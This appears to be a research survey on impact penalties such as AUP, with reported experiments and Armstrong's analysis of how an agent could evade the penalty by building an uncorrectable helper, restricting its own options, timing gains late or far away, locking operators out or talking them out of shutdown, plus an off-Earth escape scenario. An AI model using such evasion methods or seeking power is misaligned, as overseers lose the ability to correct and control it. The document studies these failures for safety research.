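Training for points raised the power score by 64% over random play. The artificial conscience removed nine-tenths of that increase and reduced the agent's points by only 7%. Steering during play reduced power further, but half-steered agents lost almost half their points, and fully steered agents earned no more points than random play. The two steered rows average results from agents that the classifiers each steered away from one kind of misconduct, so most of those agents were not specifically avoiding power.

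The artificial conscience produced the best result here for a penalty on power. Unlike AUP, it needs a model trained on labeled examples of power-seeking, so it loses AUP's main advantage, which is that nobody has to describe what the agent should avoid. It can also miss any kind of power that the labels leave out.

Reducing one kind of misconduct could increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that power-seeking, killing and physical harm tended to fall together, while deception and spying tended to rise. They attribute this to the games, which often offer deception as a milder alternative to violence. Steering could also undo earlier training. When they reversed the direction of the classifiers' steering, agents trained with the artificial conscience committed more violations, in some categories nearly as many as agents trained only for points.

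All of these agents played poorly, and the best collected less than a third of the available points. Mujtaba and colleagues also tested LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, which scored close to random play on both power and points. Adding an ethical instruction to its prompt hardly changed either score.

### Penalties on language-model agents

Overman and Bayati adapted AUP to much stronger language models in 2026. In their version, several weaker models act as overseers and score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is the total amount by which these scores differ from those for a safe default action. The overseers' scores replace the attainable utilities, so the penalty no longer measures the agent's options.

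In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a MACHIAVELLI game while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. Without a penalty, Sonnet 4.5 committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9% and the reward was 49.0. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always taking the safest action. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so these rates depend on its judgement.

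A second test used 300 real software problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and for about half of the problems the experimenters secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Always choosing the most thorough solution solved 29.0% of the problems but let a flaw through in 55.0% of cases. Always choosing the least thorough solved 12.0% and let no flaws through. With a target of 5%, the penalty held the rate of flaws to exactly 5.0%, but only 14.3% of the problems were solved. Some of the thorough solutions that solved problems also contained flaws, so the loss of usable work was smaller than the drop from 29.0% to 14.3%. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to preventing very rare catastrophes.

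A penalty can also change what a language model learns. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents that were rewarded in training for completing a task and penalized for specific harmful actions, such as deleting files or dropping a database. On a benchmark the model could rarely solve, the penalty cut harmful actions roughly sixfold. The agent took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 without the penalty, so the reduction did not come from doing less. In simpler artificial tasks, violations fell almost to zero while the success rate stayed high. These penalties work because a program can recognize the forbidden actions, but recognizing power in general is much harder.

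None of these experiments measured whether penalizing a language model's options makes it seek less power. This may be hard to measure because power-seeking may be rare in ordinary tests. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports signs of it in 1.82% of 2,800 tasks completed by advanced models, or about 51 tasks, of which 40 remained after calibration. The same method readily detected power-seeking when the experimenters told a model to seek power. A penalty that halved the rate would change the outcome of only about 20 to 25 tasks in 2,800, so a convincing test would need many more tasks or situations more likely to elicit power-seeking.

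### Whether any agent could have built a helper

To find a way around a penalty, an agent must be able to plan, and its world must contain such a way. The gridworld agents could plan perfectly for nine steps, but they could only move or wait, and nothing in their worlds could act for them. The SafeLife agents had far more possibilities but a limited ability to learn. The algorithm behind most of them seemed unable to learn levels one at a time, so the experimenters trained it on eight at once.

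SafeLife did contain material that an agent might have used to build a helper. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the game, explains that patterns in the Game of Life can in principle carry out any computation, given an infinite grid and the right starting arrangement. It adds that such patterns are fragile and extremely unlikely to arise by chance. An agent that can create living cells might still build a pattern that keeps working after the agent leaves, but Turner and colleagues do not report any agent doing so. In the MACHIAVELLI games, a player can gain an ally only if the game's writer included that choice.

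The language models that wrote software or ran commands had the most realistic opportunity to get around a penalty on their own options by building something to act for them, because a program can go on acting after the agent that wrote it has stopped. But the penalties in those experiments were based on overseers' scores or lists of harmful actions, and none measured the agent's own options, so the experiments did not test whether an agent would evade such a penalty this way.

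## How a helper lets the agent gain power without penalty

A helper, or "subagent", is a machine that an agent builds or sets in motion. AUP measures power by what the agent itself could achieve, so a helper counts only as far as the agent could use it. A helper that ignores the agent can therefore become far more capable than the agent without changing the agent's attainable utility. Stuart Armstrong worked through the consequences in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

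Naiff and Goel call AUP and relative reachability indexical penalties because both depend on what a particular agent could bring about. The term comes from the study of language, where "I" and "here" are indexical because what they refer to changes with the speaker. In AUP, V is always the attainable utility of the penalized agent, not of the helper or of the two working together.

### A short cut past the red button

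Armstrong's agent is in a gridworld with a blue button and a red button. Its task is to get a robot onto the blue button, which earns a reward of 1 the first time. The red button is used only to define the penalty, through a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on that button. Each turn, the agent can move one square, handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak or do nothing. It can also assemble a helper from three parts that lie beside it.

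The agent starts eight steps from the red button, so its attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is V = γ⁸, or 0.430 if γ is 0.9. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so V under the inaction baseline stays at 0.430. Armstrong begins with a penalty on gains alone:

penalty = max(0, V(now) − γ⁸)

The agent incurs no penalty as long as it stays at least eight steps from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one. On the square next to the red button, V would be 0.9 and the penalty 0.470. If the penalty weight λ is high, the agent's best route on foot is a long winding corridor that takes 28 turns. A one-way door beside the blue button blocks the short way back to the red one, so the agent incurs no penalty at the end of the long route either.

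A helper can walk through the short corridor in nine turns. Suppose the agent needs five turns to build it.

| Plan | Turns until a robot presses the blue button | Penalty | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the long corridor | 28 | 0 | 0.9²⁸ = 0.052 |
| The agent builds a helper, which takes the short corridor | 5 + 9 = 14 | 0 | 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229 |

The plan with the helper is worth more than four times as much, and it remains better as long as building takes fewer than 19 turns.

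The helper passes one step away from the red button. It could press the button on the next turn, so its own attainable utility for the red button is 0.9 at that moment. But the formula contains only the agent's V. The agent is still at its starting point, eight steps from the red button, and the helper's program will take the helper straight on to the blue button, so V is still 0.430 and the penalty is 0.

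Armstrong then removes the one-way door. The last squares of the long corridor now lie seven, six, five and four steps from the red button, so the agent incurs penalties of 0.048, 0.101, 0.160 and 0.226 as it crosses them, or 0.534 in all before discounting. The agent can no longer walk to the blue button without a penalty, but building the helper still incurs none. So an agent can have a reason to build a helper even when the helper is no faster, because every other way of finishing the task is penalized more.

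Armstrong acknowledges that there is no real power to be gained near this red button, but there was in an earlier version of his example. There, a robot that steps on certain squares gains the ability to teleport anywhere, and teleporting is the only way to reach the red button. The penalty keeps the agent off those squares, because stepping on one would bring the red button within reach. A helper can step on one and teleport to the blue button. The helper then has the power that the designers wanted to rule out, while the agent's V is unchanged.

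### Why the agent has to give up control

The short cut works only if the helper doesn't take orders from the agent. Suppose the helper stood next to the red button and would obey if the agent shouted "go south!" The agent's best plan for the auxiliary goal would then be to shout, which would get the button pressed on the next turn. V would jump to 0.9 and the agent's penalty would be 0.470, the same as if the agent were standing next to the button itself. An obedient helper would therefore have to take the long corridor.

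People sometimes do something similar with money by putting it into a trust and giving up every right to direct it. The founder can no longer spend the money, but the trustees keep spending it for the purpose the founder chose. Likewise, the agent chooses the helper's purpose when it writes the program, then gives up the right to change it.

The agent has to be careful about this even during construction. If it had a finished robot with a blank memory, it could program the robot to run for the red button, and that possibility might raise V. So the agent writes the program early, makes it hard to change and attaches the legs last. Armstrong's program for the inaction baseline tells the helper to do nothing until it sees that the agent is not pursuing the red button, and then to do as it pleases within certain limits. V depends on what would happen if the agent did pursue the red button. The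 helper would then stay still and the agent would walk its eight steps, so V would still be γ⁸.

An agent that gives up control can no longer correct its own mistakes, including any fault in the program. This makes the plan riskier for an agent that is unsure of its programming, and such an agent might prefer the long corridor.

The loss of control works against one purpose of AUP, which penalizes gains partly to keep the agent open to correction. An agent that evades the penalty in Armstrong's way has a reason to build a helper that nobody can redirect, because even a helper that obeyed only its human owners could raise V if the agent could persuade them to pass on a request.

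The helper doesn't have to be clever or even resemble an agent. Armstrong remarks that a boulder would work if the agent could set it rolling in the right direction. This makes it hard to add the helper's abilities to the penalty, because a boulder doesn't obviously have other options, such as turning south, for the penalty to count.

### What the helper still cannot do

Armstrong's helper is not entirely free under the inaction baseline. We can see what limits it by comparing three amounts of reward for the auxiliary goal:

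reward the two machines actually bring about ≤ V of the agent ≤ V of the agent and helper together

The inequality on the left holds because the agent could always continue its present plan, so its best plan for the auxiliary goal is worth at least as much. The inequality on the right holds because two machines that both pursue a goal do at least as well as one machine that pursues it beside a helper with a fixed program. When the helper is passing the red button in the short corridor, the three amounts are 0, 0.430 and 0.9.

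A penalty on gains limits the amount in the middle, and therefore what the two machines actually do, but not what they could do together. The designers wanted to stop the agent from becoming able to press the red button quickly. With a helper, the penalty ensures only that no robot will press it sooner than the agent could have at the start.

Suppose anyone who takes the short corridor has to step on the red button. As the helper approaches, the agent's best plan for the auxiliary goal is to wait, and V rises from 0.478 to 1. Before discounting, the penalties add up to 2.25, about ten times what the plan could earn, so the agent would do better to send the helper the long way round.

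This limit may be weak, as a small change to the auxiliary goal shows. Suppose the red button gives its reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The helper can then cross the button without triggering the reward by pausing for one extra turn, which makes its stay even. The agent still can't cross without a penalty, because V depends on the best the agent could do for the auxiliary goal, and from the button it could always choose to stay for an odd number of turns.

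Armstrong compares what is left of AUP to "twenty billion questions", a measure from his paper with Levinstein. It penalizes changes in a very long list of facts about the world, relative to what they would have been without the AI. Naiff and Goel give the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples. The penalty is not indexical, because it applies whether the AI, a helper or a boulder causes the change. Its designers would choose the facts so that any large undertaking disturbs some of them. But AUP's auxiliary goals may be a few random reward functions, chosen to gauge what the agent could do, and a helper might gain great power without disturbing them.

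### When the penalty looks back only one step

AUP normally uses the stepwise baseline, under which doing nothing is never penalized. Once the helper is running, the agent can therefore do nothing forever without penalty, whatever the helper does, even if it presses the red button. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong points out that every impact measure, including twenty billion questions, fails in the same way with this baseline, because when the agent does nothing, the two states of the world being compared are identical.

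The agent can still be penalized, but only for the turns it spends building the helper. Armstrong gives the helper a two-line program that makes it do nothing for its first two turns and then do whatever the agent wants.

Suppose the agent assembles the helper on the next square toward the red button, so that the agent is eight steps from the button and the helper is seven. If the helper could move at once, it would reach the button in seven turns, which would raise V from 0.430 to 0.478. With the pause, it needs nine turns. The agent can walk there in eight, so walking remains its best plan and V stays at 0.430. The step that completes the helper therefore has the same Q as doing nothing, even though the helper will be free to move two turns later.

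In the discussion under Armstrong's main post, one reader concluded that, in general, an agent can build a helper slightly worse than itself at each auxiliary goal and then let it run on its own. The same reader noticed that the penalty applies the same way to helpers and people. The stepwise baseline is designed so that the agent isn't penalized for what others do, such as the customer who eats the sushi, so the agent isn't penalized for what an independent helper does either.

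Other auxiliary goals may be harder to leave undisturbed, since a second robot could easily make them easier or harder to achieve. Armstrong proposes programming the helper so that, if the agent began to pursue such a goal, the helper would assist or obstruct it just enough to keep V at its old value. The helper might, for instance, dismantle itself, leaving the agent where it would have been without a helper. Once it is clear that the agent is not pursuing the goal, this restriction no longer applies. The agent never does pursue it, so the helper never has to provide the assistance or obstruction.

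Inaction rollouts close part of this gap, because they also predict what the helper will do while the agent stays idle. According to Armstrong, they in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the helper. The helper must then respect the limits of the inaction baseline again, so it may gain the ability to teleport but may not press the red button. The version of AUP that let itself be shut down in the gridworld experiments used rollouts, so this weaker protection applies to it. Armstrong adds in *(In)action rollouts* that if designers base the rollout on a policy other than doing nothing, the helper can tell from the agent's behaviour that the prediction does not describe the real situation, which leaves the helper almost unrestricted.

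### Penalties on losses

So far the agent has been penalized only for gains. To examine losses, Armstrong moves the red button close to the long corridor, 15 steps from the agent. The agent now incurs a penalty whenever V falls below γ¹⁵, or 0.206, which happens when it is more than 15 steps from the button. Only the short corridor would take it that far away.

The agent can build a helper and send it through the short corridor without penalty. The agent itself stays behind and can still walk to the red button, so it keeps the ability the penalty was meant to preserve. This is therefore not the same evasion, though it looks similar.

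Armstrong makes the test harder by supplying parts for a helper without legs. To make the helper mobile, the agent has to hand over its own legs, and the agent then cannot reach the red button. If the helper then ignores the agent, it may stay off the red button for the next 15 turns, in which case V drops below 0.206 and the agent is penalized. Or it may press the button in time, which keeps V up until the press. But the button works only once, so V then falls to 0 and the agent is penalized 0.206 on every later turn.

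An obedient helper avoids this. If the agent can order it onto the red button at any time, V stays high even though the agent has no legs and never gives the order. So when the agent is penalized for losses, it needs a helper it can command, and the two machines together can still do everything the agent could do before.

This holds generally because the agent and helper together can do at least as much as the agent alone, which is the inequality on the right of the earlier comparison. If the agent has lost no ability, the pair has lost none either. But the inequality does not limit the pair's gains, which may be large even when the agent has gained nothing.

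| What the penalty counts | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Neutralized | Still works |
| Losses in the agent's own ability | Neutralized | Still works |
| Gains in the agent's own ability | Neutralized | Mostly neutralized |

AUP penalizes both gains and losses in V, so to avoid a penalty, the agent needs a helper that obeys enough to preserve V but not enough to raise it. In Armstrong's example, the agent could originally have reached the red button in eight turns, but it has given its only legs to the helper. The helper stays within eight steps of the button and is programmed to take exactly eight turns to get there if the agent orders it to go. V therefore stays at γ⁸. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but having a bank card that can be used to get more at any time.

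Armstrong illustrates the extreme case by drawing the agent sealed in a box inside its own helper. The helper would obey the agent only in circumstances that never arise, which keeps V at the level that avoids a penalty. Otherwise the helper acts freely. Since it pursues the same task with a milder penalty, it is in effect the original agent with most of its restrictions removed.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses of reachability, so under the inaction baseline a helper does not let the agent avoid the penalty. Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine the purpose of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, since AUP was meant to limit power and relative reachability was meant to keep states of the world reachable.

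This is a limited success for relative reachability, because a penalty on losses never restrained power. Naiff and Goel add that the power a helper makes available can also weaken the penalty. A sufficiently powerful agent can make large changes and still be able to reach every state it could reach before. In the room with three vases, an agent with a workshop that can restore any vase could smash all three and be penalized only for the time the repairs would take.

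### Restricting itself without a helper

Armstrong sees the helper as one example of a broader flaw. V depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can change V by "adding restrictions to its own future actions". It can do this with a lock, a line in its own program, or anything else that removes an option.

In the first gridworld, the agent could disable its ability to turn while walking and then go down the short corridor itself. On the square next to the red button, it would be one step away but unable to turn and take that step, so V would not rise and a penalty on gains would be 0. Without building anything, the agent would have done what the penalty was meant to discourage.

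AUP would penalize this crude version, because an agent that can never turn again can no longer reach the red button, and AUP penalizes losses as well as gains. It would not penalize a subtler restriction, such as a steering lock that opens after a delay, if the agent set the delay so that reaching the red button always took eight turns in total. When the agent was one step from the button, for example, the lock would take seven turns to open. V would therefore stay at γ⁸ all the way down the corridor. The lock has the same effect as the helper that takes exactly eight turns to carry out an order.

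A rule against building other machines would not repair the penalty, because the penalty measures an agent's power by choices that the agent itself can remove. A helper gives the agent very fine control over V, since the helper's program can respond to many different situations. But the agent can also evade the penalty without a helper, which leaves no second machine for the designers to find.

Naiff and Goel point out that an agent might persuade a person to do its work instead of building a machine. They compare this to AI boxing, the problem of whether an AI sealed off from the world could persuade people to let it out. The condition about control still applies. If the person would do anything the agent asked, the agent could ask for the red button, and V would rise. But a person who has come to share the agent's aim and would refuse any other request adds nothing to V.

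### Objections to Armstrong's argument

Armstrong gives his agent a much richer set of actions than a gridworld usually offers, including assembling a helper robot, talking to it and giving it a program that depends on what has happened before. A Markov decision process can represent this if the state records the helper's program and how many turns the helper has been idle. The gridworlds used to test AUP offered no such actions, so the argument doesn't affect those results. It undermines only their extension to agents that can write and start programs.

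Some of Armstrong's programs tell the helper to behave differently when the agent is pursuing an auxiliary goal. Another objection, from a commenter, was that this requires reading the agent's mind, which falls outside the mathematical framework. Armstrong replied that the helper only needs to watch the agent. If the helper gets out of the way whenever the agent moves, the best plan for the red button always begins with a step towards it. Anything else the agent does, including standing still, shows that it has some other aim.

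The red button is a single auxiliary goal, but AUP can use many. Each goal adds a constraint, and Armstrong concedes that a large set would impose a great many. Some of these constraints are easier to satisfy than they look, because V for each goal describes what would happen if the agent pursued that goal alone. The helper can therefore prepare a separate response for each goal, rather than needing one response that keeps several values steady.

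The limits on what the helper actually does are stricter, because they apply to all the goals at once. Suppose the helper will leave the world in some lasting state, and each auxiliary goal gives that state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the agent could originally have secured a reward of 0.75 per step on every goal. If the final state gives more than that on any goal, the agent could get the higher reward by not interfering, so V rises and the agent is penalized. With 30 goals, the number Turner and colleagues used in their gridworlds, a state chosen at random avoids this penalty with probability 0.75³⁰, or about one in 5,600. A helper that can choose among millions of states would find hundreds that avoid it, and some may suit its task very well. With 100 goals, the probability is about one in three trillion. Adding goals could therefore restrain a helper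 considerably, but it would also restrain the agent's ordinary work, because useful changes would raise the reward available on some goals above its old level. In SafeLife, AUP also worked badly with more than two auxiliary goals.

Building a strong helper may also change V. An agent that can build helpers could build one for the red button or any other auxiliary goal, and V includes those options. If the agent uses up its parts on a powerful helper for its main task, it can no longer build the simpler ones. Its attainable utility may then fall for every auxiliary goal, and AUP would penalize the loss heavily. Armstrong recognizes that construction will probably use up some of the agent's resources, but he expects the helper to be available to assist with the auxiliary goals, enough to bring each V back to its old value. That is plausible if the helper is more capable than the agent and can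 spare the effort. It is less plausible if the helper has to be ready to serve conflicting goals, or if the agent is penalized for many turns before the helper is complete enough to make up the loss.

Krakovna raised a more practical objection in reply to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. With rollouts, she argued, the agent escapes the penalty only if the helper achieves none of the auxiliary goals, and designers can choose goals so that any helper will achieve at least one. Her example is a reward for reaching any state other than the one that existed before the agent created the helper. The world stays in that state if the agent waits without building anything, but a helper changes it by moving about, so the agent is penalized for building one. Designers only need a way to recognize the starting state, not a definition of a helper. The proposal suits an environment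 that doesn't change while the agent waits. In an office or a street, the state changes anyway, so the auxiliary goal is achieved with or without a helper.

Armstrong answered that the penalty for building a helper has to be larger than the penalties for other ways of getting the task done. Designers want the agent to do some work, so they have to set λ low enough for at least one useful plan to be worth its penalty. An intelligent helper can control the auxiliary values much more precisely than an agent working directly, so building the helper may be the useful plan with the smallest penalty.

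Krakovna agreed that this is the right comparison and gave a reason why it may favour building the helper. With rollouts, an agent driving on a winding road is penalized every time it turns the wheel to avoid a crash. An agent that has built a helper can stop acting and avoid these repeated penalties. If the drive takes 20 turns of the wheel at 0.05 each, the penalties total 1 before discounting. Building a robot chauffeur for a single penalty of 0.4 would then be the better plan, even though that is eight times the penalty for one turn of the wheel.

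## Power gained where the penalty does not measure it

An agent can gain power without a penalty, even without a helper, if the gain falls outside what its designers chose to measure. AUP compares attainable utilities for certain goals, over a certain stretch of time and often for a certain place. It measures only how the agent's own abilities differ from what they would be if the agent did nothing. Designers can widen the penalty in any of these respects, but a wider penalty also penalizes ordinary work more.

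### When survival is the only auxiliary goal

Turner examined a penalty with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent is on and 0 once it is switched off. Survival looks like a good gauge of power because money, hardware and hiding places all make an agent harder to switch off. An agent that collects them raises its attainable utility for survival and incurs a penalty.

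This measure has an upper limit. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips faces a 0.1% chance of shutdown at each step. If γ is 0.99, its V for survival is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. If nothing could ever stop the agent, V would be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. So V can rise by at most about 10%, even if the agent becomes able to make a thousand times as many paperclips.

In Turner's own example, the agent gains power without raising its measured survival. It builds a machine that watches its behaviour. If the agent ever began to pursue survival for its own sake, the machine would step in and hold its chances to their original level, so V for survival stays at 91. Because the agent in fact pursues paperclips, the machine never interferes, and the agent can gain as much power as it likes. Armstrong's self-imposed restrictions work in the same way. Turner's example adds a reason to expect an agent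 to look for such restrictions. Agents usually gain power to do better at their own goal, so a thorough search for the best plan will tend to find plans that improve the agent's prospects at that goal without changing the measured value.

In principle, designers could prevent this by including every goal in the penalty. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner proved that if the auxiliary goals include every goal a computer program could express, an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve at least one other. To do better at its own goal, the agent must make certain futures more likely, and those futures also score highly under at least one other goal.

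The theorem guarantees some change, but it may be small. The guarantee can also fail for smaller sets of goals, even infinite ones. One reader of the post imagined a world in which every vase and flowerpot is already broken beyond repair, and the auxiliary goals reward intact vases and flowerpots in infinitely many different proportions. All of these goals have a value of 0 whatever the agent does, so no action incurs a penalty.

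No real system can use every computable goal, because AUP needs separate Q-values for each one. Adding goals can also dilute the penalty. Suppose there are 1,000 auxiliary goals, each with a no-op value of 10, and an action doubles the agent's attainable utility for one of them. The penalty is 10 divided by the total of 10,000, or 0.001. An ordinary action that shifts every goal by 1% has a penalty of 0.01, ten times as much. If the designers raise λ until the agent refuses the first action, it will refuse the ordinary one too.

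Turner expected a penalty that measures only a few goals to be enough, because power raises most attainable utilities together. That is plausible when an agent gains power in the usual ways, such as by earning money. It is less reassuring when a capable agent is searching for a way to gain power without affecting the goals the penalty measures.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) still uses a chosen set of auxiliary goals, such as keeping the off-switch working or preserving the power supply. It ranks the penalty above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. This strongly protects whatever the goals cover but makes very wide coverage impractical. Turner's theorem implies that if the set contained every computable goal, any plan that improved the agent's prospects at its task would also change its prospects for at least one goal in the set, so the agent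 would do nothing.

### Gains that arrive late

Attainable utility discounts the future, so power that arrives late adds little to it now. Suppose an agent signs a contract for a computing centre that will open in 500 steps and then raise the agent's attainable utility for an auxiliary goal by 100. The next table shows how much this gain adds to V when the agent signs.

| Discount factor γ | Weight after 500 steps | Present value of a gain of 100 |
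|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | 0.66 |
| 0.996 | 0.135 | 13.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.606 | 60.6 |

If a step is one second, 500 steps take about eight minutes. If a step is one day, they take more than sixteen months.

With the stepwise baseline and γ at 0.99, the agent receives a penalty for 0.66 when it signs. It receives no further penalty as the opening approaches, because by then the centre will open regardless of what the agent does.

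Discounting can make the contract attractive when the task has a higher discount factor than the auxiliary goals. If the factors are equal, the agent's interest in the centre shrinks in the same proportion as the penalty. But with γ at 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the auxiliary goals, a gain of 100 on both is discounted to 60.6 for the task and 0.66 in the penalty. Designers could easily end up with such a mismatch, since Turner and colleagues found auxiliary goals harder to learn as γ approached 1.

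An agent can also gain power that arrives late as a by-product of its task. Suppose signing the contract earns a task reward of 1 immediately, and the penalty has a weight of 1 and no scaling. The agent would give up that reward to avoid a penalty of 100, but not to avoid one of 0.66. So it would sign even if it had no interest in the computing centre, and it would still get the centre 500 steps later.

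An inaction rollout moves the comparison to a later moment. Turner said on AXRP in 2021 that the rollouts in his gridworlds ran to the end of the episode, which was 15 or 20 steps. The computing centre would still count as only 0.80 after 20 idle steps, but it would count as 37 after 400. Designers therefore need to know roughly how long to wait, and Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may foresee long-term effects that people do not. If the rollout is too short, designers who lower λ until the agent does something useful could stop at a setting that only looks safe.

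One of Turner's early tests shows an agent timing its actions around the end of the comparison. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog. The penalty for each action assumed that the agent would then stand still for the rest of its plan. Stepping into the dog's path was therefore penalized even if the agent would keep walking. The agent waited until its plan was almost over, when too little time was left for standing still to matter, and then crossed.

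The delay was harmless in that test, but an agent could time a gain in power in the same way. Turner uses "impact shunting" to mean delaying an effect until the agent's working period, or the period over which the penalty measures attainable utility, has ended. He noted that the penalty captures less and less long-term impact as the end of the working period approaches, and left open how long agents would wait to exploit this. He suggested measuring the penalty both immediately and after a wait, and using the larger value, to catch abilities that the agent gains and then loses.

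A longer comparison increases the penalty on harmless work. Most actions slightly change the chance that people will switch the agent off. If an action changes that chance by one percentage point, attainable utility shifts by roughly 1% for every goal. This adds noise to the penalty that has little to do with whether the action was dangerous.

A comparison over unlimited time may leave the agent unable to act. Turner's early formula measured penalties in units of a trivial action, making one paperclip. He suspected that the measured effect of this action would shrink to zero over unlimited time. When the unit is zero, the formula gives every action except the no-op a prohibitive penalty.

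### Gains made in another place

Suppose an agent manages a warehouse, and its auxiliary goals all concern the warehouse, such as keeping the aisles clear and the forklifts working. If the agent buys machines in another country, whether it incurs a penalty depends on how soon the machines could affect the warehouse. They count toward the penalty even if the agent does not intend to bring them to the warehouse.

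Suppose the machines would raise V for the warehouse goals by 100 on arrival, and γ is 0.99. Before then, they add 60.5 to V if the agent needs 50 steps to bring them back, 36.6 if it needs 100, and 0.66 if it needs 500. An inaction rollout would not raise the last figure, because the machines stay 500 steps away until somebody ships them, whereas the computing centre opened by itself while the agent waited.

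The number of steps may have little to do with physical distance. A computer on another continent could help with warehouse goals almost immediately because it can send back results in seconds, while a mine on the same continent might take years to make any difference. The agent avoids the penalty only if it cannot quickly use what it gains to its advantage in the warehouse.

The agent also needs a use for the machines where they are. Machines it can never bring back are useless to it if its task is only to run the warehouse, but it can use them anywhere if its task is to earn as much money as possible. A penalty that covers one region is therefore safer when the agent's task concerns only that region.

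*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) sets out the model that Thorstad criticizes, in which an agent takes the resources from regions it doesn't care about. The agent's utility is a sum over all regions, and it can use resources from a common pool in any of them. A plan is a "cheap lunch" if every step returns at least the resources it uses and at least one step yields new ones. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually return the energy used to make them.

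Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, but acting there would supply resources that let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then involves taking resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

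They illustrate this with a universe in which each region is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a cell, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the cell, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If it does not value a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every cell in that region except perhaps one. If it does value the region, it still burns cells or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 is left. In either case, people who lived there and wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

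The model contains no penalty. A regional penalty, with auxiliary goals only about the warehouse, would give the agent no direct reason to spare anything outside the warehouse, so other regions would be in the same position as the one the agent burned. In this model, however, resources from any region enter a common pool and are available everywhere at the next step. If those resources were useful in the warehouse, V for the warehouse goals would rise almost immediately and the penalty would apply. The agent could avoid the penalty only if something delayed the resources or stopped them from reaching the warehouse.

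Potapov (2026) argues in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* that an advanced AI could gradually leave human control by building its own industry in space, without first fighting for control of Earth. He expects this to take decades or even a century and suggests Mars as one possible site. At first, the AI would depend on Earth for precision parts, which would give it a reason to cooperate. As its factories became able to make more of what they needed, people would have less power to shut it down.

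This argument is qualitative, with no experiment or worked-out model. Potapov uses it to question whether conflict on Earth is inevitable. He does not claim that AI systems would stop seeking power, and he does not discuss penalties on options. But the route he describes would suit an agent whose auxiliary goals concern only Earth. If each step is a day, power 30 years away has practically no weight when γ is 0.99, and only a third of its full weight when γ is 0.9999.

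The penalty would have more effect early on, because the agent would need money, rockets and factories on Earth, and these would increase what it could do here. Computers in space would also add to the penalty while they could send useful results back. The agent would avoid the penalty only for industry that offered little help on Earth within the time the penalty covers.

Potapov also suggests that Earth would matter less to an AI with its own industry elsewhere. A model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares gives a reason to doubt this. In it, an agent with a rich supply of energy in one place still takes a smaller supply in another, unless taking it would use up more than it yields or the agent values that region as it is.

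Designers could add auxiliary goals for other countries or space. The agent would then have to predict its effects on places it has never observed, and it would be penalized for remote work its designers want, such as ordering parts from abroad. The limited range of attainable utility lets AUP ignore a slight shift in the planets' orbits, but it also makes AUP give little weight to a distant power base.

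### Weakening other people

An agent can also come to dominate others by weakening them. Suppose an agent could attain 10 on each auxiliary goal if nobody interfered, but there is a 2% chance that its operators would stop it at the outset, leaving it with 0. Its V for each goal is therefore 9.8. If the agent locks the operators out of the computer network, V rises to 10. Dividing by the no-op values gives a penalty of only about 0.02, although the operators have lost everything they could do through the network.

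The penalty depends on how the operators would have behaved. If there were a 50% chance that they would stop the agent, locking them out would raise V from 5 to 10, and the penalty would be 1. If the agent needed their help with the auxiliary goals, locking them out would lower V, which AUP also penalizes. The penalty gives the least protection to people who neither help nor hinder the agent, including operators who trust it so much that they would hardly ever stop it.

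Manipulation raises a similar difficulty, because an agent may persuade its operators that they don't want to press the off-switch while leaving them physically able to do so. Turner said on AXRP that AUP does not really prevent manipulation, except when the agent would manipulate people to gain power. Talking the operators out of pressing the switch would greatly increase V if they were about to press it, but would barely change V if they had no plans to. In the second case, the agent would weaken a safeguard and incur almost no penalty.

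Relative strength also affects whether an agent has a reason to cooperate. In the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent that doesn't otherwise care about people trades with them only while this brings in more than taking what they have. Some researchers expect powerful AI systems to trade with people because trade benefits both sides. That expectation assumes trade brings in more than taking, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider reasonable only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent could become much more powerful than people by weakening them, even if its own abilities, as AUP measures them, stayed almost the same.

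To cover relative power, designers would also have to measure what people can do. A penalty on every change in people's options would discourage the agent from providing help, such as a treatment that lets a patient walk again. Penalizing only losses would allow the treatment, but designers would still have to decide whose losses count, because an agent that helps one company win a contract reduces the options of the company that loses it.

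Competition between developers makes it harder to maintain any penalty that makes an AI less useful. On AXRP, Turner described a simplified case in which designers can reliably set how much impact an AI may have. Firms would still be under pressure to set the limit a little higher than their rivals, each deciding for itself how high was safe, and he expected somebody to set it too high.

### Agents that start out powerful

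A penalty on change does little about the abilities an agent already has. Suppose a company gives an agent the administrator passwords to its network on the first day. Doing nothing leaves the agent with that access, so the no-op values are already high. The agent can read private messages without becoming more able to do anything that the auxiliary goals measure.

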